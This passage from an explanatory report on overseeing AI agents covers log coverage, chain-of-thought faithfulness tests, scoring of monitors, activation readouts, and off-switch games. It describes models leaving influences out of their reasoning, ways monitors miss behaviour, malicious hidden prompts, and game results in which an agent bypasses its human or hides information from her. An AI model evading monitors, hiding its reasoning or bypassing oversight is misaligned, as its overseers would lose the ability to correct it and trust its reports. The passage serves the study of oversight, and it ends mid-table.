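In Liu and colleagues' basic model, every new token comes from the model. An agent's context also includes tool results, so the owner has to see those too. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) treats an agent's context as a compression of its history, and on long runs a harness may literally compress the history by replacing old messages with a summary. Many different histories could lead to the same summary, so if the summary is in the log, the owner still knows the present context but can't work out the history from it.

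Memory files undermine the theorem, which depends on old text leaving the state. Suppose the agent noted in its memory file last month that two suppliers are the same company. Its log looks the same with or without the note until a bill arrives from one of them. The owner could reveal the difference sooner by sending a test bill, much as Liu and colleagues optimised the user's input. She could more easily open the file if she knows it exists.

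The subagent's context is hidden in a similar way. If the subagent reports that all 25 documents match, it might have read every document or skipped ten of them. The main agent would receive the same report and act the same way in either case. Logging the subagent's calls would show which had happened.

In an ordinary transformer, the activations add no information beyond the text and the weights. Some other models, such as Mamba, which Mabrok and Zafari study, carry a separate hidden state from one token to the next. An observer with the weights and all the text since the start could still recompute that state, at least if the calculations are deterministic. But an observer who began watching halfway through couldn't assume that the earlier text had stopped affecting it. The simple rank test doesn't settle whether this observer could work out the state, because Mamba's coefficients change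 with its input.

A pending job can determine what an agent does even when it doesn't appear in the agent's context. Suppose an agent scheduled a payment on Monday for Friday, and the message has since left its context window. Until Friday, a copy of the agent without that job would have an identical context. The owner can tell the two apart only if she has the job queue, or a log that goes back to Monday and includes any cancellation.

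Designers can also make part of the state easier to see by moving it outside the language model. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate component tracks what the agent should believe about facts it can't see directly. The model chooses actions based on that belief, without access to the raw record of past actions and observations. A principal could log the belief at every step but would still have to check how the model used it, since a correct belief doesn't guarantee a sensible action.

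### Knowing the state without understanding it

Suppose the owner now gets the complete trace, the system prompt, the subagent's context, the memory files, the job queue and the model's weights. Together these determine the agent's state, but she may be unable to understand them in time to act, which is a problem of legibility. Reading a 150,000-word trace at 250 words a minute would take her ten hours. More time wouldn't always help. The number sequences in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained enough information to identify the favourite animal, but nobody could have identified it by reading them.

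A record can also be easy to read but leave out part of the agent's state. The owner could read a one-page summary of the invoice run in two minutes and learn nothing about the ten documents the subagent skipped. Monitorability scores grade how well a reader can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from its visible reasoning and actions, so they do not measure observability in the control-theoretic sense.

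To explain an agent's action, its owner needs to know which parts of its state made the difference, and she may have to compare runs to find out even when she knows the full state. Suppose the agent holds back a bill for 6,000 euros. Its context includes a note that the bill is in dispute and a rule to hold every bill above 5,000 euros. The owner can see both, but the trace doesn't establish which of them led the agent to hold the bill. Because she has the weights, she can run the step again without the note, then restore the note and run it without the rule. If the agent holds the bill both times, either reason may have been enough. If it pays when only the note is missing, the note was necessary.

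Explanations that refer to a model's internal beliefs are harder to check. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used a small transformer trained on artificial sequences because researchers can calculate the correct belief for such sequences, whereas a model's true internal belief about a natural-language task isn't available. Even there, an edit to the activations could improve the intended result without evidence that it had worked through the intended internal direction. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

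### Why she still can't say what it will do next

With the complete trace and the weights, the owner can calculate the probability of each possible next token. If the model picks tokens at random, she can't know which it will pick. Even if the agent's most likely action has a probability of 95% at each of 20 steps, the chance that it takes that action every time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Its later actions will also depend on emails that suppliers haven't yet written. The weights don't give her a quick formula for the agent's behaviour, so she generally has to run it to find out what it would do.

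An agent can also be predictable without being observable. In the insulated room, each thermometer reading is half the previous one, so anyone can forecast the readings perfectly without knowing the temperature of the walls. A hidden difference that never affects the output can't spoil a forecast of it. The difference could still cost the owner money if it affects something she doesn't see, such as an account missing from her reports.

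The more common danger is probably a difference in internal state that hasn't yet shown in the output. Liu and colleagues deliberately constructed hidden prompts with this effect, taking less than ten minutes on old graphics cards to find them. In one example, GPT-2 began its answer to a greeting with "I'm a student" under both a harmless hidden prompt and a malicious one, then named a university under the first and asked for money under the second. A user judging the model by its first few words would have had no warning, but someone with the hidden prompt and the weights could have run the model further and seen the request in advance.

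The owner can similarly copy her agent's complete state into a test environment, write plausible replies from suppliers, and run the copy from that state 200 times. If it pays a disputed bill in 12 of those runs, she can estimate the risk at 6%, give or take about three percentage points. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well she imitated the suppliers and whether she copied the whole state, and she can't use it to determine what the real agent will do this afternoon. If she left out a memory file that mistakenly lists two suppliers as one, none of the runs will include that mistake, and more runs won't reveal it.

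## Measuring what can be seen of a deployed agent

The owner of the invoice agent will never see its complete state. She has a log of its tool calls, perhaps some of its written reasoning, and whatever the developer has published about the product. Someone with the model's weights can also read its activations. Each of these sources needs its own measure, and a good result on one is poor evidence about the others.

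### What the log records

Trace coverage is the share of an agent's tool calls that its log records. In the invoice run it is 75%. The log records all ten payments and all 30 ledger edits, but only 35 of the 60 reads (58%). A reviewer can use it to find out where the money went, but not whether the agent read a supplier's contract before paying, because the subagent may have read it in a call that wasn't logged.

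The main difficulty is finding the total number of calls. A log can't show how many it left out, so the owner needs a second record to compare it with. If her document store lists 60 reads and the agent's log lists 35, she knows that 25 are missing from the log. She can also check payments against her bank statement. For calls that leave no second record, a tester can have the agent make a known number by each route, including through a subagent, and count how many reach the log.

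A log entry containing only "Payment, 14:02" counts as a recorded call, as does one with the amount, the recipient and the bank's reply. A second figure, the share of calls logged with their contents, would distinguish the two.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, is developing conventions for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, which records when an operation started and ended and which operation started it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model. If the invoice agent's harness produced all these spans, the subagent's reads would appear beneath the span that started the subagent, and an auditor could count calls the same way for another firm's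 agent.

Both documents still have the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, and OpenTelemetry tells developers who already use version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default. Two agents can therefore both follow the conventions and produce logs that don't match. TinyFish objects that the conventions identify the software but not the delegation. An auditor could learn from the agent's ID, name and version which build paid a bill, but not who authorised it to pay bills or within what limits.

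People outside the firm don't have the log. A supplier who receives an email from the invoice agent may not know that an agent wrote it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assess three measures: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved and which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Unlike watermarks on text or images, identifiers would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. The logs would record interactions between several agents and effects that appear only later. Chan and colleagues outline versions of each measure that differ in how much they reveal and how much they intrude.

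By the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had published stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website could check. Six agents used strings like those of the Chrome browser, so a website would probably take them for ordinary visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

### Planting a hint

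Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful to the extent that it states what led to the answer. Nobody can check that directly for an ordinary question, so researchers introduce a known influence and see whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models.

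Young first gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. Each model then got the same questions with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another language model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The score is

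faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depended heavily on the hint, averaging 35.5% when the hint appealed to the model's earlier answer and 79.4% when it mentioned unauthorised access. Model size explained little of the variation, since models with similar parameter counts could differ by more than 20 points.

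The rate also varies between studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues measured 39% and Young measured 74.8%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference from Chen and colleagues' result.

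The measured faithfulness rate also depends on how the same answers are judged. Young scored all 10,276 influenced answers with a second method, which searched for keywords and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model wrote "a professor favours B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose B, the two methods could easily score it differently. A faithfulness rate is therefore not much use, even for ranking models, unless the judging rule is reported with it.

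There is also some noise in deciding which answers a hint influenced. A model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers might switch to the hinted one by chance, and would then be marked down for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Young reduced these chance switches by having the models pick the most likely token each time.

The test is artificial, but models also leave things out when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

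### Scoring a monitor

A principal usually wants to catch particular things, such as a payment made without checking the order, and doesn't need to know everything that influenced the agent. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published evaluations built around this aim. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions.

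The evaluations cover whether some influence changed the answer, which steps the model took, and what the output is like. Examples include whether a hint swayed the model, whether it used a certain theorem in a mathematics problem, and whether it cheated on a coding task (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of the evaluations with a monitor that reads the reasoning and the task context but not the final answer.

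Properties of the output are the simplest to score. Sensitivity is another name for the hit rate, and specificity is the share of good cases that the monitor does not flag. The usual summary is their geometric mean, √(sensitivity × specificity), or their product, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses as its main measure. Suppose the invoice agent skips the order check in 20 of 100 runs.

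| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product | Share of runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 15 of the 20 bad runs and 8 of the 80 good ones | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 87% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Flags half of the runs at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

The product is zero for a monitor that never flags anything, even though such a monitor classifies 80% of runs correctly. Random flagging can score up to 0.25, so a score near 0.25 is no evidence that a monitor works.

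Influence is harder to score because nobody knows which runs it changed. Suppose a supplier's email presses for urgent payment of a doubtful bill. The agent recommends paying in 60% of runs with the email and 45% without it. Let p₁ and p₀ be these two rates. The smallest share of the recommendations that the email can account for is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

If π is the share of those recommendations in which the monitor finds that the email played a part, the sensitivity is

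min(1, π / R)

With π at 10%, it is 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4.

Because R is a minimum, the score can be too generous. The email might also have influenced runs that would have ended in a recommendation to pay anyway. If it influenced half of the recommendations and the monitor detected it in a quarter of them, the score would be a perfect 1. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the score uses observed outcomes to estimate a counterfactual. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the email.

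A model could also reach a sensitivity of 1 by listing everything in its context as an influence. Guan and colleagues therefore combine sensitivity with specificity. Bürger and colleagues leave specificity out because they think such experiments rarely establish that something had no influence. They acknowledge that a model that lists everything would get a perfect score on their measure.

Bürger and colleagues tested the hope that a model's written reasoning becomes monitorable once the model needs it to answer. This could explain the low scores, because in many earlier tests the model could have answered without any reasoning, so what it wrote may have been a justification added afterwards. They gave models hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from a patient's record. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis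 without reasoning, then removed one item from the record and measured how often the diagnosis changed.

For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses on average, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" had influenced at least 24%. The model almost never named either as a factor in its written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues then left the earlier reasoning unchanged and added the missing item only once the model had settled on its answer. Sex now had just 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine item 14%. So most of the influence seems to have worked through the reasoning, even though the model left it unstated.

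This is good evidence against the simple rule that necessary reasoning is readable. It doesn't establish how often a monitor would miss misconduct, because the tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to become monitorable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the property in question. Their method takes far too much computation for routine use. For each record, it needs up to 2,000 samples with an item and as many without it, and the experiments used about 5,000 GPU hours.

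OpenAI's September *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which can run some of their layers repeatedly before writing a token, and so do more of their work outside the text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the method until nobody can read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

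The value of readable reasoning depends on how much a monitor could detect without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages. If a monitor catches 70% of the invoice agent's skipped checks from tool calls alone and 75% with the reasoning added, at the same specificity, the owner loses little when the reasoning is hidden. She depends on the reasoning if the monitor catches only 20% from tool calls alone.

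### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations contain information that never appears in its output. Researchers have found patterns in them that represent the length of a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and being in an evaluation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the Jacobian lens, a method for turning activations into words.

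A model processes each token through a series of layers. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations h at one layer would change those at the last layer, h_final, for the same token and later ones. It averages this effect over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The readout then skips the remaining layers and applies the average effect in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

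W is the model's own final step, which converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The other two functions rescale the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words these activations would tend to make the model produce across many contexts, even if it is about to write something else.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through the sentence, the lens readout contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither number appeared in the text. In a more practical use, the readout flagged a prompt injection (text planted to take over an agent) in search results the model was reading.

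Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing the model's activations and checking whether the output followed, since a plausible word in the readout doesn't prove that the lens works. They told the model to think of a sport, and the readout before its answer was "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with the "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the replacement item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

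That could happen with any direction in the activations that carries the same concept. To check, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to derive a pattern for each concept, then split it into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder succeeded in only 5%, although it held about 93% of the pattern's variance. This is a much stronger test than a single successful edit because the remainder serves as a control.

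The researchers also tested the lens on models with known defects. One had been trained to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick". False alarms seem rare, at least in simple cases. When the model was not told to think of a concept, that concept almost never appeared in the readout.

Missed concepts are the greater problem. The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the basic lens detects only concepts that match a single token. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the question was about tense. The model was using the information in both cases, so a word missing from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information. According to Anthropic, most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple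 facts, doesn't involve these readable patterns.

Words that do appear in the readout still need interpretation. When the model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, "damn" appeared in the readout in 82% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the concept, but they haven't shown that the failure caused the word. A principal could still use the readout as a monitor without settling what the words mean. To test the monitor, a tester would plant duplicate bills and count how often words such as "duplicate" appear for those bills and for ordinary ones.

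The owner of the invoice agent can't run that test if her agent uses a rented model, because the lens needs the model's weights and activations. Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can apply it to Claude. The public website Neuronpedia shows readouts for some open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. A firm that runs its own open model could use the method today if it employs someone who can interpret the results.

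### What developers publish

A principal choosing an agent has to rely mostly on its documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for 45 kinds of information about each of its 30 agents, up to the end of 2025. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many products aimed at businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

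Ways to stop an agent were better documented. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so an owner with a faulty invoice agent would also have to stop her customer-service agent.

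The index also had eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of these 240 entries were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Only Claude Code had information in all eight entries.

These are counts of what is documented. The researchers created accounts and used demonstrations where they could, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. The counts therefore don't show whether a documented stop button works, or whether an agent without one in its documentation can be stopped. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but the researchers received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents. A blank entry is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, but good evidence that a customer would struggle to find out whether it exists.

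People need different information about a system, so publishing more doesn't help everyone equally. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, therefore grades the transparency of autonomous systems separately for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each audience, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Designers can use the levels as targets, and assessors can use them to grade a finished system.

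An agent with a complete but highly technical log might get a high grade for investigators and a low one for users. A single average would hide the difference. The standard measures what a system makes available to each audience. Someone still has to test whether a person in that audience can use it to find a mistake.

### What each party sees

Suppose the owner buys her invoice agent from a software company, which rents the model from an AI company. She is the user, the software company is the deployer, and the AI company is the provider.

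| | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of a payment on the firm | yes | only what the tools report | only what appears in requests |
| The subagent's calls | no | yes, if the harness records them | as separate requests |
| The system prompt | no | yes | yes |
| The full reasoning | perhaps a summary | only if the provider passes it on | yes |
| Activations | no | no | yes, if it records them |

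No column is complete. The owner knows that a supplier phoned to complain about a missing payment, but she can't see the system prompt that led to the payment being missed. The provider could apply the Jacobian lens, but it can't reliably tell which of the agent's requests belong to the same run and doesn't know about the phone call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes the same split for business platforms such as HubSpot Breeze, where neither the platform nor its customer can fully see what the other contributed. OpenAI can see more of ChatGPT Agent because it supplies the model, the harness and the environment in which the agent runs.

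Providers limit what others can see when they summarise or withhold reasoning. If the full reasoning mentions 75% of the influences planted in a test, and a summary keeps 40% of those mentions, its reader learns of only 30% of the influences. A provider's monitorability score for the full text therefore doesn't apply to a customer who gets the summary. Someone who sees only the final answer can learn even less. Using keyword counts, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young regards this as suppression, but the questions asked for a single option, so the models had little reason to explain themselves.

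Privacy rules can remove part of the record for everyone. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists two such measures for protecting users, which are not recording a model's inputs and outputs and letting users delete logs after a certain period. If the software company deletes its logs after 30 days and the owner finds a duplicate payment in her quarterly accounts, the trace coverage for that payment may have fallen from 100% to zero. Coverage figures should therefore include the age of the calls. Keeping everything creates a privacy risk, since the invoice agent's log contains suppliers' bank details and private correspondence.

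The records that remain may be more than anyone can read. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can record their own activity automatically, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Volume is also a problem for software. OpenTelemetry's earlier conventions recorded each message as a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that, according to Greptime, they were painful to search and connect. Newer versions store the conversation in the span itself or in a single event.

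If the owner's agent did 50 runs a day, it would make 5,000 calls and log 3,750 of them. At ten seconds per entry, she would need more than ten hours to read a day's log. If she read a random 5% of the entries instead, she would see fewer than 4% of the agent's calls. An automatic monitor could check every entry, but it would still miss the subagent's calls, which aren't in the log. With a specificity of 0.90, it would also send her about 375 false alarms a day, which would take about an hour to read.

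## How the three parameters depend on one another

An agent's autonomy, its principal's power to override it and the principal's ability to observe its work often change together. If they always did, an assessor could measure one and infer the others. Researchers disagree even about whether more autonomy has to mean less human control.

### One axis or two

On the older view, the more autonomy an agent has, the less control its principal has, because only one of them can make each decision. The view applies even to well-designed agents, since people use agents for work they don't have time to do, and they rarely have time to check all of it.

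Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the single axis from human control to automation, which his own textbook once repeated. He plots automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim high on both. A camera automates a great deal, but the photographer still feels in charge, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing has low automation and high human control. The best argument for two axes is that people can have a power without using it, as when a train passenger could pull the emergency brake but never does.

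Shneiderman and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his framework, warn against both excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's remedies for excessive human control include locks that prevent a drunk driver from starting a car.

His "human control" is also broader than the power to override. A pianist has a lot of it because she plays every note, but there is no agent for her to stop. In cases like this, his second axis measures how much of the work the person does, which is nearly the inverse of autonomy. A fair test of the two views should therefore compare autonomy with override alone. Four ways of paying a firm's bills cover the combinations of autonomy and override.

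| | Strong override | Weak override |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | An agent chooses the payments alone, and the bank holds each for 24 hours so that the owner can cancel it | An agent chooses the payments alone, and each is final at once |
| Low autonomy | An agent proposes each payment and waits for approval, and the bank holds it for 24 hours | Software makes only the payments the owner types in, and each is final at once |

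A system's autonomy does not determine how much control its owner has, since the top-left and bottom-right arrangements are both easy to build. In the bottom-right arrangement, the owner makes every decision, but if she types 4,000 euros instead of 400, she cannot recover the extra 3,600.

The older view is more accurate as a claim about people's time. Suppose the owner in the top-left arrangement needs one minute to judge a payment and has an hour a day. She can check every payment if there are 60 a day, but only a tenth of them if there are 600. The agent decides every payment alone in both cases, so its autonomy is the same, but her override is much weaker in practice when there are 600. The 24-hour hold also has drawbacks, such as lost discounts for prompt payment. Designers can therefore combine high autonomy with strong override, but they have to accept delays, use more of someone's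 attention or provide better tools for checking.

### A stop button without a view of the agent

Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in switching to manual override. Pilots could override MCAS, but a pilot who doesn't know a system exists has little chance of overriding it in time.

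The invoice agent's accounts show the same dependence. Suppose 90 of 100 runs go well and earn the owner 10 euros each, and the other 10 lose her 50 euros each. A stopped run earns and loses nothing.

| | Her stop order works | Her stop order doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| She can recognise the bad runs | 900 euros | 400 euros |
| Good and bad runs look the same to her | 400 euros | 400 euros |

When the runs look the same, she has no basis for stopping the bad ones in particular. Stopping all of them would leave her with nothing, so she lets them all go ahead and the button adds no value. A perfect log adds no value either if she can't act on it. If she recognises a share o of the bad runs without false alarms, and each stop works with probability q, her gain is

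gain = 500 × o × q

If the log exposes 60% of bad runs (o) and the stop mechanism works 90% of the time (q), she gains 270 euros. A perfect stop mechanism would add 30 euros, and a log that exposed every bad run would add 180. The better investment depends on which factor is lower, so she needs to measure both.

Override and observability are sometimes useful without each other. If each bad run lost 200 euros, the agent would lose money overall, and the owner would be better off stopping it, even without seeing what it was doing. A log can help her choose a different agent next month even if she can't stop this one today. Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability captures only part of the dependence, because its vigilance condition requires only that the owner act well on what she knows.

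### An agent that can disable its off switch

So far the stop mechanism has been outside the agent's reach. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that could disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it alone. In the game, the agent moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent aims to maximise the human's payoff but doesn't know exactly what that payoff is.

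Suppose the invoice agent estimates a 60% chance that a bill is genuine. Paying it is worth 50 euros to the owner if it is genuine and costs her 40 euros if it is false. The owner knows whether the bill is genuine.

| Agent's choice | Bill is genuine (60%) | Bill is false (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | +50 | −40 | +14 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | +50 | 0 | +30 |

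Waiting is worth 16 euros more than paying at once, which is exactly the expected loss that the owner prevents (0.4 × 40). If U is the value of the action to the human, the incentive to wait is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting instead of acting. With a rational human, neither is negative, and both are positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the agent useful information about her payoff, so an agent that serves her has a reason to let her decide, even without a separate rule about obedience.

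The incentive to wait for the owner's answer shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the bill is genuine, waiting is worth 49.50 euros and paying at once is worth 49.10, a difference of 40 cents. The game includes no cost for the owner's answer. If asking took up 2 euros' worth of her time, an agent that included this cost would no longer ask.

Whether the agent should wait for its owner also depends on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the right decision with probability r, whatever the bill. If the agent is 60% confident, it should still wait if r is above about 65%, but if it is 99% confident, it should wait only if r is above 99.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

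Their own model of a fallible human assumes that she errs mainly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, given its value, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value. C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second is the loss from her overruling the agent at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the normal curve and this model of human error are typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

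Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it defers more but achieves less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An agent can also be too ready to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a robot that can block its own shutdown or cause it, and should do neither. An invoice agent that switched itself off at every difficult bill would never disobey, but it would leave those bills unprocessed.

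### When the agent and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its first example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows their shared payoff if the code runs. If it doesn't, they get zero.

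| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision without revealing the code type, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and agree on version 2.0. Their average payoff across the four cases is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant bypass her half of the time, even though they want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

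The assistant's silence about the code causes the problem. If it always waited but also reported the code type, she could run the code only when it matched her computer, and they would average (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. A harness that forced the assistant to wait in silence would lower their average payoff by 0.75 per game, but with a one-word report they would do better than under either policy. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is an optimal policy if the human knows everything the agent knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the agent knows everything the human knows. The first case applies when the agent can pass on its entire observation to the human.

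A second example shows that the agent does not always defer more when the human learns more. The example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely kinds of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the assistant always waits and she agrees only on version 2.0, which averages 1. If she can see the whole number, the pair does best when the assistant runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, and she refuses only on version 1.0. They then avoid only the −5 outcome and average 8/6, or about 1.33.

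The assistant asks less because asking only about code B lets her know which code she is deciding about. If it asked about both kinds of code, she couldn't tell them apart. On version 1.0 she would refuse both, and they would lose the +1 from code A. Someone who counted its questions would see deference fall from every case to half of them, and might conclude that her oversight had worsened.

Giving the agent less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring. Better information never lowers the average payoff if both sides play optimally, but it can if the human ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals. An agent serving such a person might have a reason to hide information from her for her own benefit, which would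 be a serious problem for observability.

These proofs show that such cases exist but don't establish how common they are. The games last one round, asking carries no penalty, and the human is rational except where she ignores the agent's behaviour. Garber and colleagues also warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it isn't always the one she would want. After improving a log, a tester should measure again how often the agent asks, rather than assume that the figure has risen or that a fall is bad.

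### Seeing, predicting and directing

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that designers can't build a good human-robot team by dividing tasks between people and machines, because what one party does depends on what the other is doing. It asks designers to support observability, predictability and directability together. Broadly, each party needs to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do, and influence it.

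Their simplest example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but relying on it creates a new need to control where it goes. Delegating to an AI agent has the same effect. The owner of the small firm didn't need to stop or monitor an invoice agent while she was paying the bills herself.

Predictability affects how much time the owner must spend on observing and overriding the agent, though it is not one of the three parameters of delegation. If the invoice agent may pay bills at any time in a 40-hour week, the owner has to be ready to intervene throughout. If it makes the same payments, with the same log and stop button, only on Fridays at four, she can inspect the list for ten minutes beforehand.

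Johnson and colleagues write that the main challenge with systems that adjust their autonomy while they work is to identify what to adjust and when. They add that designers struggle to predict how a change will affect the whole system. If the agent starts to pay small bills without approval, for example, the owner loses both the chance to refuse and the prompts that told her what it was doing. Someone who measured only the change in autonomy would miss the fall in observability.

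Johnson and colleagues want robots to be more like teammates. Shneiderman objects that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners" and should be tools that support people. The disagreement affects who should be responsible for the work and how an interface should present the machine. It has little effect on what to measure, because a person needs to see, anticipate and direct a powerful tool just as much as a partner.

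### One score or three

A single score would make agents easy to compare. For a buyer who values all three parameters, an assessor could score each one from 0 to 1 and take the average.

| Agent | Autonomy | Override | Observability | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
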